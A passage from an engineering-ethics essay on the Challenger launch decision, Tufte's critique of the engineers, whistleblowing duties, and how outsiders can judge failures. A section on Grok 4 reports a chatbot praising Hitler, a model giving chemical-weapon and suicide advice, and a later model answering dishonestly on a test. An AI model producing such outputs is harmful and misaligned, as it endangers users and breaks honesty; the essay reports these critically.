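| Flight of October 1985 | 75°F | Yes, leaving grey grease along arcs of 30 and 40 degrees |
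| Challenger (forecast) | 27 to 29°F | Unknown |

These figures alone do not show that cold causes leaks, because the four coldest motors had none and the warmest had one. Boisjoly answered both objections. The four coldest were development motors, and workers had repaired holes in their putty before firing them, so their seals were better protected than seals in flight. As for the warmest motor, much less gas had escaped from it at 75°F than had escaped from another at 53°F.

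NASA asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern, and he could not. He later testified that he had no data to do so but knew that the conditions were "away from goodness" (Rogers Commission, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*). He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how O-rings recovered.

Boisjoly argued against launching at 29°F because a seal had come close to failing at 53°F, there was a physical reason to expect colder seals to do worse, and nobody had flown in such cold. He did not claim to know the chance of failure, and his argument could not have established it, but it was a good argument for waiting.

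### How Thiokol reversed its advice

At first Thiokol's managers supported the engineers. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, thought the data were inconclusive and objected to setting a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. Kilminster asked for a five-minute break to confer off the line, which lasted about half an hour.

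Jerry Mason, Thiokol's most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Mason testified that the managers had considered tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them.

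Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that every field joint would fail would have been wrong, because five of Challenger's six held.

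Witnesses disagreed about the end of the call. Mulloy and Hardy testified that a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed or had further comments, and that nobody spoke. Boisjoly wrote that NASA accepted the new advice without discussion. If the manager did ask, an engineer in Utah could have told NASA in one sentence that the engineers still objected. Boisjoly testified that he had already made his case, and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

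The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. It thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

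### What testifying cost Boisjoly

Before the first closed hearing, on 14 February 1986, Thiokol's lawyers told the company's witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly ignored them, as he recounts in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. About five days later he gave a commission member his memos and activity reports. On 25 February he publicly contradicted Mason's suggestion that the engineers had been divided.

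From mid-March Thiokol kept Boisjoly away from NASA and from the main redesign work, while telling him how important he was to it. On 1 May the head of the company's aerospace operations rebuked him for airing its dirty laundry. The next day Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission how their jobs had changed. The Commission published the testimony, Congress criticised the company, and Thiokol officially restored both men to their old positions. Boisjoly considered the restoration superficial. Some colleagues thought the two men's testimony was damaging the company.

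Boisjoly went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. From January 1987 he received disability pay of 60% of his former salary, which would stop after two years. These details come from his own account, which does not include Thiokol's side. In *Closing Remarks* he wrote that he would testify again, even knowing the consequences. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent his last years lecturing on workplace ethics. He died in 2012.

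### How Boisjoly's position differed from an outsider's

Boisjoly had design data, had examined the damaged joints himself and knew the results of Thompson's tests, so he met any reasonable version of NSPE's requirement for knowledge of the facts. Even so, he did not have enough information to say how likely the joint was to fail. An outsider usually cannot even tell which missing test or record matters most.

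On 27 January, he also warned people who could still postpone the launch that it was hazardous. An outsider who explains the failure afterwards is too late to prevent it.

Boisjoly also stayed within official channels. Before the accident he wrote to his managers and spoke in NASA's reviews. Afterwards he gave documents and testimony to an inquiry that had asked for them. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* he quotes advice that engineers should use normal channels first and any available avenue if those fail, but he notes that the engineers who opposed the launch all kept to their chain of command. Philosophers still debate when an employee should go further and blow the whistle, but those debates concern duties to an employer, which an outsider does not owe to the product's maker.

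Boisjoly was cautious about the cause, even though he had expected this joint to fail. Within a day of the accident, a colleague studying the video thought he could see flame coming from a booster. Boisjoly suspected a joint but worked out several scenarios that fitted the video, and one of them proved right. He had already seen a correct warning come with a wrong prediction. Thiokol's propellant experts had said that a leaking booster would explode at ignition, so when Challenger cleared the tower, his colleague Bob Ebeling whispered that they had dodged a bullet. The joint had leaked for about two seconds at ignition before something plugged it, and flame broke through again almost a minute later. An outsider with the same video should be at least as ready to consider more than one possible cause.

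### Tufte's charge against the engineers

Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his books on presenting data, argued in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997) that the engineers could have prevented the launch with one good graph. He agreed that they had reached the right conclusion about the cold, but thought their 13 charts were so poor that NASA had good reason to be sceptical. None of the charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all 24 earlier flights. They gave temperatures for only two of those flights, and left out the undamaged flights that would have shown whether warm launches were safer.

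Tufte gave each flight a damage score that combined erosion, heating and blow-by, then plotted the scores against temperature. Every flight below 66°F had some damage, while most of the warmer flights had none. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far below any on the graph. Tufte wrote that with that graph or an equivalent table, "no one would have dared" to launch, and that the people who made the charts "didn't quite know what they were doing".

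The last remark assigns blame. A critic writing in Design Observer (*Edward Tufte*, 2003) thought the Challenger analysis had cemented Tufte's reputation, and others repeated the charge with errors of their own. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini, in AskTog's *The Challenger*, blamed the launch on two charts that showed rows of little rockets in date order. According to Tufte, Thiokol prepared those charts for the Commission after the accident. Tognazzini later withdrew much of the blame from the engineers but kept criticising the charts.

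### The engineers' reply

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) published a reply in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Wade Robison taught applied ethics at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and the other two authors, David Hoeker and Stefan Young, had taken a class there on the accident. They began with three conditions for judging whether someone is at fault:

- competence: whether the person had the necessary skill
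- voluntariness: whether the person acted freely, or what limited their freedom
- knowledge: what the person knew or believed, or could and should have known

If something goes wrong and two of these conditions hold, they argued, we should look for the problem in the third. Tufte had assumed that the engineers acted freely and had the temperature data, so he concluded that they were incompetent. That conclusion does not follow if they did not have the data.

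The three conditions are a useful check before assigning blame, but they do not cover every case. A competent, free and informed person can knowingly do wrong. Such a person can also make a reasonable decision that turns out badly, and then perhaps nobody is at fault.

Robison and colleagues made three specific charges against Tufte:

- He assumed that the engineers had temperatures for every flight, when they had O-ring temperatures for only two.
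- He plotted general O-ring damage, when the engineers feared that cold rings would not seal at all.
- He mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures.

The first charge against Tufte is the most important, and it largely succeeds. According to the paper, Boisjoly drew up a list in September 1985 of data the engineers needed, including the air temperature at each launch, and nobody supplied any of it. Even with the air temperatures, someone would still have had to calculate how warm each O-ring had been. Tufte took his figures from the Commission's report and a 1988 study, both published after the accident, and did not show that the engineers had them beforehand. He listed no interviews with the engineers among his sources.

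The evidence for this charge has two weaknesses. The paper does not cite a copy of the September list, and the request that Boisjoly described under oath was for data on how O-rings recovered, not for launch temperatures. Tufte could also point to the Commission's finding that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the flight history, although a careful analysis would have linked damage to cold. That is a fair criticism of both organisations, but a much weaker one of a few engineers with an hour to prepare, one of whom had apparently asked for the temperatures months earlier.

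The second charge is only partly right. Tufte's score did include blow-by, as his critics acknowledge, though they are right that the engineers were mainly worried about a ring that did not seal, and a combined score hides that problem. But a graph of blow-by alone would probably have been less persuasive than Tufte's. By his count, only two earlier flights had blow-by in the field joints, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and NASA had already used the warmer flight to dispute the effect of cold.

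The third charge looks mostly mistaken. Robison and colleagues state that all of Tufte's temperatures except 53°F and 75°F were air temperatures, but give no source for this. Tufte labelled his graph as showing the temperature of the joints, and he reproduced a Commission graph of the seven damaged flights with an axis labelled "Calculated Joint Temperature". He did mix the two in his forecast of 26 to 29°F for Challenger, because 26°F was the air temperature and the O-ring forecast was 27 to 29°F, but this makes almost no difference to his argument. If the other figures are calculated joint temperatures, the first charge is stronger, because the engineers could not simply have looked them up in weather records.

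Tufte dismissed the four development motors as nearly irrelevant because they had never flown. Robison and colleagues replied that ground firings put more stress on the joints than a flight does, so the tests were good evidence that O-rings could hold below 53°F. Their reply also omitted the fact that the putty in those motors had been repaired. Boisjoly's 1987 paper had treated those repairs as a reason to discount the tests.

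Readers should be more careful with the reply because Boisjoly had a part in it and was defending his own conduct. His name is on the paper, but the text refers to him in the third person. The opening note explains how the other three authors came to write it but doesn't mention his role. A sentence stating his personal interest would have helped. His involvement also makes the paper valuable, because few other people could say what the engineers had asked for and not received.

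Robison had presented the criticism at a conference by 1999 and returned to it in *Ethical Presentations of Data* (2017), but Tufte does not appear to have published a reply.

*On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a teaching page from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that nobody can know whether a better graph would have stopped the launch, and that Tufte's own graph finds a pattern in very few data points. The engineers' charts were poor but did persuade Thiokol's managers at first, and Hardy had said that he would not overrule them. The launch went ahead because the managers changed their minds after NASA objected. A clearer graph might have helped Lund resist, but Tufte was far too confident that it would have, though Robison and colleagues accepted that the engineers could have presented their case better.

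### Were the managers wrongdoers?

The usual version of the story has honest engineers and reckless managers. Boisjoly told it this way himself, calling the managers' private discussion unethical and blaming "intense customer intimidation" by NASA. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) also blames management practice at both organisations.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but that the managers were not guilty of misconduct. In her account, people at NASA repeatedly saw evidence that something was wrong with the joint and gradually came to accept it, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

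The engineers' own records support much of this. After the January 1985 leak, the review board's chart called the joints acceptable for flight. Robison and colleagues write that the engineers themselves judged the risk tolerable then. The main chart Boisjoly presented on 27 January was unchanged from the August briefing, and he testified that it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. When he objected to the cold, he was objecting to a departure from a practice he had reluctantly accepted.

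Vaughan's explanation also fits the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which she discusses in a later preface. If different managers made a similar mistake 17 years later, the first managers' characters were probably not solely to blame. But her argument concerns the decision to launch, and does not excuse Thiokol's later treatment of Boisjoly or the failure to tell senior officials that the engineers objected.

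The three conditions for judging fault also apply to the managers. Lund was an engineer, and he had heard the evidence. Whether he was to blame depends partly on how freely he acted under pressure from his customer and his boss, and on what he believed about the joint. A commission had to question witnesses under oath to get even partial answers. An outsider who called Lund reckless in the week of the accident would have been guessing about both his freedom to act and his beliefs.

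### How ethics courses use the case

Most courses ask students to put themselves in Boisjoly's place. The Texas A&M guide asks what he should have done differently, and reminds students that he had a family and would have struggled to find another job. The Online Ethics Center's teaching version, *Roger Boisjoly*, offers possible responses at each of seven stages in the story. *Engineers, Expertise, and Organizations* (2025), a philosophy instructor's post on the Blog of the APA, uses the case to discuss how organisations discourage dissent, and asks whether Boisjoly should have done more. TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision* asks students whether they could have done better, and warns that they too will have to make decisions without all the relevant details.

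These are good questions for future employees, but they can leave students with the impression that the facts were clear and only courage was lacking. Rossow warns against this in *Engineering Ethics Case Study*, a course for practising engineers, and lists two common errors in studying failures, the "retrospective fallacy" and the "myth of perfect engineering practice". Some teaching material also gets the evidence wrong. The Texas A&M guide states that almost half of all shuttle flights had erosion in the field joints, but Tufte's table shows field-joint damage of any kind on only seven of 24 flights. Statistics teachers like to show a graph of the damaged flights alone as the one that misled NASA, but Tufte points out that two members of the Commission's staff drew it after the accident.

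Other teachers focus less on the night of the teleconference. *Space Shuttle Case Studies* (2014) recommends studying the shuttle's whole design process. In 2013, ASCE reported that McDonald's lessons included knowing a product's limits and keeping a record of past problems. An outsider might find a lesson on Tufte's mistake more useful than either, because it is the mistake an outsider is most likely to make.

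### What an outsider can use

Boisjoly's argument about the burden of proof works for outsiders when a product is still in use. In the footbridge example, an engineer who sees cracks in a surviving bridge can reasonably ask the owner to show that it is safe, without first calculating the chance of collapse. The argument does not work for blame, because an engineer who accuses the designer of negligence has to support the accusation and cannot demand that the designer disprove it.

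Boisjoly's courage is a less useful model for an outsider. His warnings deserved attention because of what he had found in the joints, and they would have deserved it even if he had risked nothing by speaking. An outsider who takes a personal risk by speaking shows sincerity, but the risk is not evidence for the claim.

The investigation also shows how easily experts can misread a photograph. By Boisjoly's account, NASA spent two to three weeks trying to prove that a picture taken during assembly showed a twisted O-ring. He had told them that it showed a smear of grease, because he had tried to twist a ring that way on his desk and could not. NASA eventually agreed. An outsider with a news photograph cannot test the actual part that way, and should say what else the picture might show.

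Tufte could have avoided his main mistake by asking Boisjoly. He published 11 years after the accident, when there was no urgent hazard to warn about, and Boisjoly was speaking publicly about the case. The professor in the ASCE bridge case also criticised a design without calling the firm that had produced it. Before calling someone incompetent, a critic should ask them what information they had at the time.

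## Whether an outsider has a duty to speak, and what prominence changes

Codes of ethics mostly cover what engineers may say in public and how they should say it. They give little help on whether an engineer who notices a danger in another company's product does wrong by keeping quiet. In Case 07-8, the NSPE board found that the educators had no duty to protest, but it assumed that the collapse no longer endangered anyone. Philosophers have written more about when an employee must speak, and their two main theories have different implications for an outsider.

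### Two theories written for employees

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, whistleblowing usually means that an insider bypasses the chain of command and discloses non-public information about wrongdoing to stop it. An outsider's criticism is not whistleblowing by that definition, but theories of whistleblowing are still useful because each has to explain why anyone owes the public a warning.

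The business ethicist Richard De George proposed three conditions under which engineers may go public about an unsafe product, and two more that make doing so a duty. Lee reproduces his wording in *DeGeorge's Conditions*.

| De George's condition | Needed for | How it applies to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Permission | Unchanged |
| The employee has told their superiors | Permission | An outsider has none at the maker; the nearest equivalent is telling the maker or owner |
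| The employee has tried every internal channel, up to the board of directors | Permission | An outsider has no such channels |
| Documents would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Duty | Hard to meet without design data |
| Strong evidence shows that publicity will prevent the harm | Duty | Possible for products still in use, but too late for the one that failed |

Many business ethicists think employees owe their firm some loyalty and so must justify speaking against it. Others think employment is only an exchange of labour for money. An outsider owes the maker no loyalty on either view. But going to the firm first also gives people who know more a chance to correct the critic's mistakes, and an outsider needs that more than an employee does.

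De George's conditions for permission include no test of evidence, perhaps because an employee usually has some. That is too lenient for an outsider, who should also meet NSPE's requirement of knowing the facts. Some teaching material is too strict. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, lists all five conditions together without separating those for permission from those for duty. An engineer who followed it literally might think they needed convincing proof before they could raise a concern.

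The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. In his view, an employee must speak when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. His reason, quoted in *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press), is that whistleblowers are usually "deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

Davis also argued that the older theory fits real cases badly. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often suffer heavily, although people are normally thought to have a duty to prevent harm only when the sacrifice is small. Some reveal wrongs that no longer threaten anyone's life, and many do not prevent the harm they report. Kline replies that Davis misread both the theory and the standard cases,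 including Challenger. He adds that complicity cannot explain why governments protect whistleblowers whose disclosures may reduce a company's jobs and shareholder value. This is a good objection, because the obvious reason to protect them is that the public benefits from what they reveal, whether or not they took part in the wrong.

An outsider has contributed nothing to the product, so they have no duty to speak under Davis's theory. They may still have a duty to warn for other reasons, since Davis was explaining only most whistleblowing. An outsider who has already commented can also become complicit. Suppose the engineer in the footbridge example told the reporter that the two surviving bridges were safe, and a week later saw a photograph of a cracked anchorage on one of them. Pedestrians may be relying on that reassurance, so an engineer who says nothing shares responsibility for the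 false confidence that comment created.

### A duty of rescue

Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond does wrong, even though they did not push the child in. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a general duty to try to prevent harm, especially when people are likely to succeed with little personal sacrifice, and treats whistleblowing as that duty applied to the workplace. An outsider can have the same duty without a workplace connection to the product.

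For an engineer, the duty plausibly depends on four conditions:

- people face a serious danger that someone can still prevent
- the engineer has knowledge that helps to identify it
- giving a warning costs the engineer little
- nobody better placed is already dealing with it

An engineer with a clear photograph of a cracked anchorage on a footbridge in use probably meets the first two. Pedestrians can see the same crack, but they may not know that the anchorage holds up the cables.

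Speaking up usually takes no more than a telephone call, but it can carry risks. In NSPE's Case 14-12, a licensing board fined the visitor after he or she gave an informal safety warning. Employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether such risks make whistleblowing admirable rather than obligatory. An outsider's own employer has less reason to retaliate, unless it does business with the maker, so this argument excuses fewer outsiders than it does the maker's employees.

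The fourth condition is the easiest to misuse. The bridge's owner is better placed than any outsider to inspect an anchorage, but that helps only if the owner knows about the crack. Fifty engineers might see the same photograph and each assume that another has called. An engineer should make the call unless they have good reason to think that the owner already knows, because people could die if nobody calls, while a duplicate call wastes only a few minutes.

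An engineer meets this duty by getting the warning to someone who can act on it, which may not require publicity. The duty does not generally extend to explaining why the first bridge fell, because investigators are better placed to do that and an outsider's theory will rarely save anyone in the meantime. Silence can therefore be wrong when an engineer has grounds to warn of a hazard, but it is rarely wrong when they have only a hypothesis about the cause, and almost never when they would only be assigning blame.

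### What prominence changes

A well-known engineer reaches more people, and more of them believe what they hear. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is correct, *B* the benefit if it is correct, and *C* the harm if it is false. The warning is worth giving when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If fame makes *B* and *C* ten times larger, the answer stays the same, so this calculation does not show that fame strengthens the duty to speak or is a reason to keep quiet. Fame does make checking first more valuable, because a day spent finding a mistake then prevents ten times as much harm.

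The benefit and harm of a warning rarely grow at the same rate as its audience gets larger. A warning about a footbridge mainly has to reach the owner, who can close it. Ten thousand more readers add little benefit if the owner has already acted, but if the warning is false, each of them may avoid a sound bridge or think less of its designer. A famous engineer who can reach the owner by phone therefore has little reason to start with a public warning.

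If a product's owner ignores everyone except a famous engineer, that engineer may have a duty to speak publicly that an unknown engineer does not. The unknown engineer may have written three times without a reply, while the famous one could get an inspection by the next morning. The famous engineer may then be the only person who can prevent the harm.

Readers also check a famous person's claims less. A reporter will probably ask an unknown engineer for evidence and a second opinion, but may print a famous engineer's guess unchecked, so famous engineers have to do more of the checking themselves. ASCE's conduct committee and the majority in Case 25-5 both expected more of prominent engineers.

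### Fame in one field and competence in another

Engineers and scientists often become famous for one kind of work and are then asked about another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and went on to promote high doses of vitamin C. When medical researchers tested the treatment and did not find the benefits he had promised, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, according to a passage from Ballantyne in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*.

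Ballantyne describes trespassers as lacking either the evidence or the skill to interpret it. A famous software engineer who explains a bridge collapse may lack both. A bridge engineer has the skill but, without design data, probably lacks much of the evidence. Fame provides neither, but an audience cannot easily tell whether a famous speaker has them, and the speaker may not be able to tell either. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a study in which the people most dismissive of scientists were those who knew least about scientific method. Those people were not experts, but an expert in one field can be just as ignorant of what another field requires.

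Before answering a reporter, an engineer could therefore consider whether they would be qualified to check the calculations. If not, they can still ask questions. Readers discussing the same post noticed that Ballantyne is mainly concerned with people who answer questions outside their field, not with people who ask them. "Has anyone inspected the other anchorages?" is a reasonable question from any engineer, although a leading question from a famous one can sound like an accusation.

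Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If specialists define them, they can dismiss anyone who disagrees. Specialists can also share a blind spot, as Vaughan argues NASA's specialists did about the booster joint. An outsider who hasn't spent years getting used to a warning sign may take it more seriously.

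This is a good reason to listen to outsiders, but it does not make them reliable. Levy and Varley offer a sensible compromise in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, if the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence and knows how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking experts' opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously. An engineer outside their field would therefore need to find out how specialists explain an apparent flaw before announcing that the specialists have missed it.

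### Competitors as critics

The outsider who knows most about a product often works for a company that makes a similar one. A competitor's engineers have faced the same design choices, run the same kinds of test and seen the same parts fail. They also gain if customers lose confidence in the product's maker. Elon Musk was in this position when he criticised Boeing's 787 battery in 2013, because his companies included Tesla, which built battery packs, and SpaceX, which competed with Boeing for space contracts.

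A competitor's interest matters most when the audience has to take its statement on trust, though it does not make the statement false. If a rival says that a battery's cells are too close together and publishes a measurement that anyone can repeat, readers can ignore the motive and check the spacing. If the rival says that its own confidential tests show the design to be unsafe, readers have to rely mostly on its honesty.

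Disclosing an interest helps the audience know when to look for independent support, and NSPE's clause II.3.c requires it from engineers who speak on behalf of an interested party. But readers still do not know how far to discount the claim, and a newspaper may print the accusation without the disclosure. Disclosure also does not stop a competitor from making only true statements about a rival while omitting that its own product has the same fault. The best remedy is for engineers to apply the same test to their own employer in the same statement, and to say so if the employer fails it.

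An engineer's statement that "this is not about competition" is very little evidence of motive, because a dishonest critic would say the same. Guessing at the motive from outside, as the majority did in Case 25-5, is no more reliable. Readers can usually judge the criticism better by asking what the critic could know.

### The criticism of Grok 4

In July 2025 two researchers publicly criticised Grok 4, a model released on 9 July by a competitor, Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI. Shortly before the release, an earlier version of xAI's Grok chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". One of the researchers' main complaints, which was easy to check, was that xAI had published no "system card" or "model card" for Grok 4. Leading developers usually publish one with a new model to report its safety tests, its limitations and the dangers they found.

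Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked at a competitor. thezvi's *AI #125* reprints his posts. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that there was no system card and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also wrote that the model offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, another competitor, called launching the model without documentation "reckless". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* also quotes Marks as saying that other developers at least do something to assess safety before release and document the findings, but "xAI does not".

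These claims needed very different evidence.

| Claim | Could an outsider check it in July 2025? |
|---|---|
| xAI had published no system card | Yes, by looking for one |
| Grok 4 gave dangerous advice | Yes, by testing the public product |
| It was unclear whether xAI had done safety training | Yes, because the claim was only about what xAI had made public |
| xAI had done no safety tests | No, because only xAI's records could settle it |
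| xAI had acted irresponsibly | Partly, by comparing its public conduct with its public commitments |

People who did not work for a rival developer confirmed the first claim. The software developer Simon Willison noted the missing card on his blog the day after the release (Willison, 2025). Barak and Marks could make this complaint without test results or source code, because it was about xAI's failure to publish them. Their employers' interest in embarrassing xAI therefore gave readers no reason to doubt it.

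They also had a public standard to apply. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI and other developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose their models' capabilities and be transparent about risk assessments. The critics therefore had better grounds for assigning fault than an engineer usually has just after a bridge collapse, at least on the narrow charge of failing to publish safety reports.

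Marks's "xAI does not" is less well supported. It could mean that xAI did not both run tests and document them, which was true of the public record, or that xAI ran no tests at all, which Marks could not have known. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. He had an interest of his own, and outsiders could not check his claim either. Marks could have avoided the problem by writing that xAI had published no evidence of any testing.

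Barak disclosed his job in his first sentence and identified his employer among the companies he was comparing. But when he praised the other leading developers for publishing model cards, he didn't mention that OpenAI and Google had both released some models before their safety reports. Marks did acknowledge that those two companies "have issues". But both competed with Marks's employer, Anthropic, and the remarks that reporters quoted include no similar criticism of it.

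xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed. It had apologised for the earlier chatbot's antisemitic posts, and said it had changed Grok 4's instructions after finding that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own.

On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). With safeguards in place, the model answered at most 1% of a set of harmful requests, even when testers tried to trick it, but it carried out 14% of the harmful tasks in a separate test where it acted for a user. Without safeguards, it scored 60% to 71% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI said that because of the model's strong biological knowledge it had added filters against misuse for weapons.

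The card shows why the missing document mattered, since xAI's own results showed a need for extra safeguards. It does not date the tests, so readers cannot tell from it what xAI had done before 9 July, and the dispute between Marks and Hendrycks remains open. The card also does not show that the criticism led xAI to publish. xAI had said in February that it would revise its draft safety framework within three months, and it released the revised version at about the same time as the card.

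Once xAI published the card, outsiders had more to check. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that about a week later Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it subsequently stopped. The post also noted that xAI had removed the name of the UK AI Security Institute from a passage on outside testing without changing the card's date. It found that xAI's next model gave dishonest answers in 71.9% of cases on a test where the company's own limit was 50%.

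Microsoft had the opposite interest from Barak and Marks, because it offered Grok 4 to its cloud customers and stood to gain from the model's good reputation. Yet Microsoft warned on its catalogue page, *Grok 4*, that the model scored lower on safety tests than other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way. The warning is unusually good evidence because it came from a company selling the model, though Microsoft also sold the competing models.

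xAI continued to publish safety documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites a California transparency law that it was written to satisfy, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, nevertheless gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute ranked Anthropic first with only a C+ and gave OpenAI a C.

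## What can be established without design data

Anyone could test Grok 4 in July 2025, because xAI was selling access to it. An engineer asked about a collapsed bridge or a crashed aircraft rarely has that kind of access. Investigators hold the wreckage and the maker has the design data, so an outside engineer must rely on images, public records, regulators' notices, similar parts, tests and arithmetic.

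### Photographs and video

Images can support observations, and also a hazard warning if they show a defect in a product still in use. They are poor evidence of what happened first, because impact and fire move things.

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found both thrust levers near idle in the burnt wreckage, but the flight recorder showed that they had been at take-off thrust until impact. Both fuel switches were set to RUN, although the recorder showed that each had moved to CUTOFF and back (*Preliminary Report*, 2025). An engineer with only a photograph of the cockpit would probably have concluded that the engines were idling and that nobody had touched the switches.

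Video also records timing, so an engineer who knows the frame rate and the length of something in the picture can estimate how fast objects moved or fell. But online copies are often cropped, compressed or filmed from another screen, and the relevant detail may be only a few pixels wide.

### Public filings and drawings

City building departments keep permit drawings, transport agencies publish bridge inspections, and court files sometimes contain test reports. These records help an outsider check whether a general explanation applies to a particular product. They can also support a hazard warning if they describe a defect in something people still use.

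A drawing shows what the designer intended, but the builder may have done something else. Inspectors record the problems they were trained to look for, so a long file on rust may only mean that nobody was checking for anything else.

### Regulators' notices

Recalls, safety bulletins and airworthiness directives are good evidence that a problem has occurred somewhere, but much weaker evidence about a particular accident. Many notices are issued for a complex product over its life, so after almost any failure someone can find one that seems to fit.

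In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a bulletin saying that operators had found some Boeing 737 fuel switches installed with the locking feature disengaged. According to the AAIB, the 787 that crashed had switches of a similar design. The FAA had not considered the problem serious enough for a mandatory order, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. The bulletin is a good reason to ask whether the locks on that aircraft worked, but it doesn't show that they had failed. A missing lock would make a switch easier to move, but something would still have had to move two switches within about a second.

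### Bought and salvaged parts

An outsider can often buy the same part new or second-hand, measure it and break it. This provides evidence about the design and can show how the part might fail. The main risk is that the bought part differs from the one that failed.

In 2013 Mark Hood, an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Chevrolet Cobalt, bought a replacement ignition switch for about $30. It had the same part number as the switch from her car, but a small plunger inside was longer, which made the key harder to knock out of position. General Motors had changed the design without changing the number. Hood could compare the two because he had access to the original switch through the family's lawsuit. An outsider with only the replacement would have tested a corrected part and found nothing wrong.

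It may also be unclear where a salvaged part has been since the accident. Taking one from an accident site may be illegal, and it can destroy evidence that investigators need.

### Independent tests and measurements

A test is strongest when it measures the danger itself. If a laboratory finds lead in tap water, people should stop drinking the water whether or not anyone knows how the lead got there. A test of how something failed is harder to interpret, because the tester chooses the conditions. An engineer who keeps adjusting a part until it fails has learned that it can fail, but not that the product met those conditions in use. Running the same test on a competitor's product helps, because if that fails too, the result doesn't show a flaw peculiar to the product under suspicion.

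### Calculations from physical limits

Physics limits what could have happened, whatever the maker's records contain. Such calculations are better at ruling out a hypothesis than at confirming one.

Suppose an engineer watches a video of flight 171 and wants to know whether its climb proves that the engines were working. An aircraft without thrust can still gain height by slowing down. If it slows from speed *v₁* to *v₂*, and air resistance is ignored, it can gain at most

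*h* = (*v₁*² − *v₂*²) / 2*g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The recorder showed a maximum of 180 knots, or 92.6 m/s. If the aircraft slowed to 140 knots (72.0 m/s), a figure chosen only for illustration, the limit is about 173 metres, or 570 feet. Drag would make the real gain much smaller. A short climb is therefore compatible with dead engines. A climb of 2,000 feet would have ruled out a loss of all thrust just after take-off.

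These calculations mislead when the engineer guesses an input and then forgets that it was a guess. An engineer who estimates a steel plate's thickness from a photograph can calculate its strength to three significant figures and still be wrong by 50%.

### Why "could have" is easier than "did"

An engineer needs one example, perhaps from a test or a similar accident, to show that a failure mode is possible. Showing that it occurred requires evidence from the event itself that would be unlikely if something else had happened.

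For two rival explanations *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*A*|*E*) / P(*B*|*E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E*|*A*) / P(*E*|*B*)]

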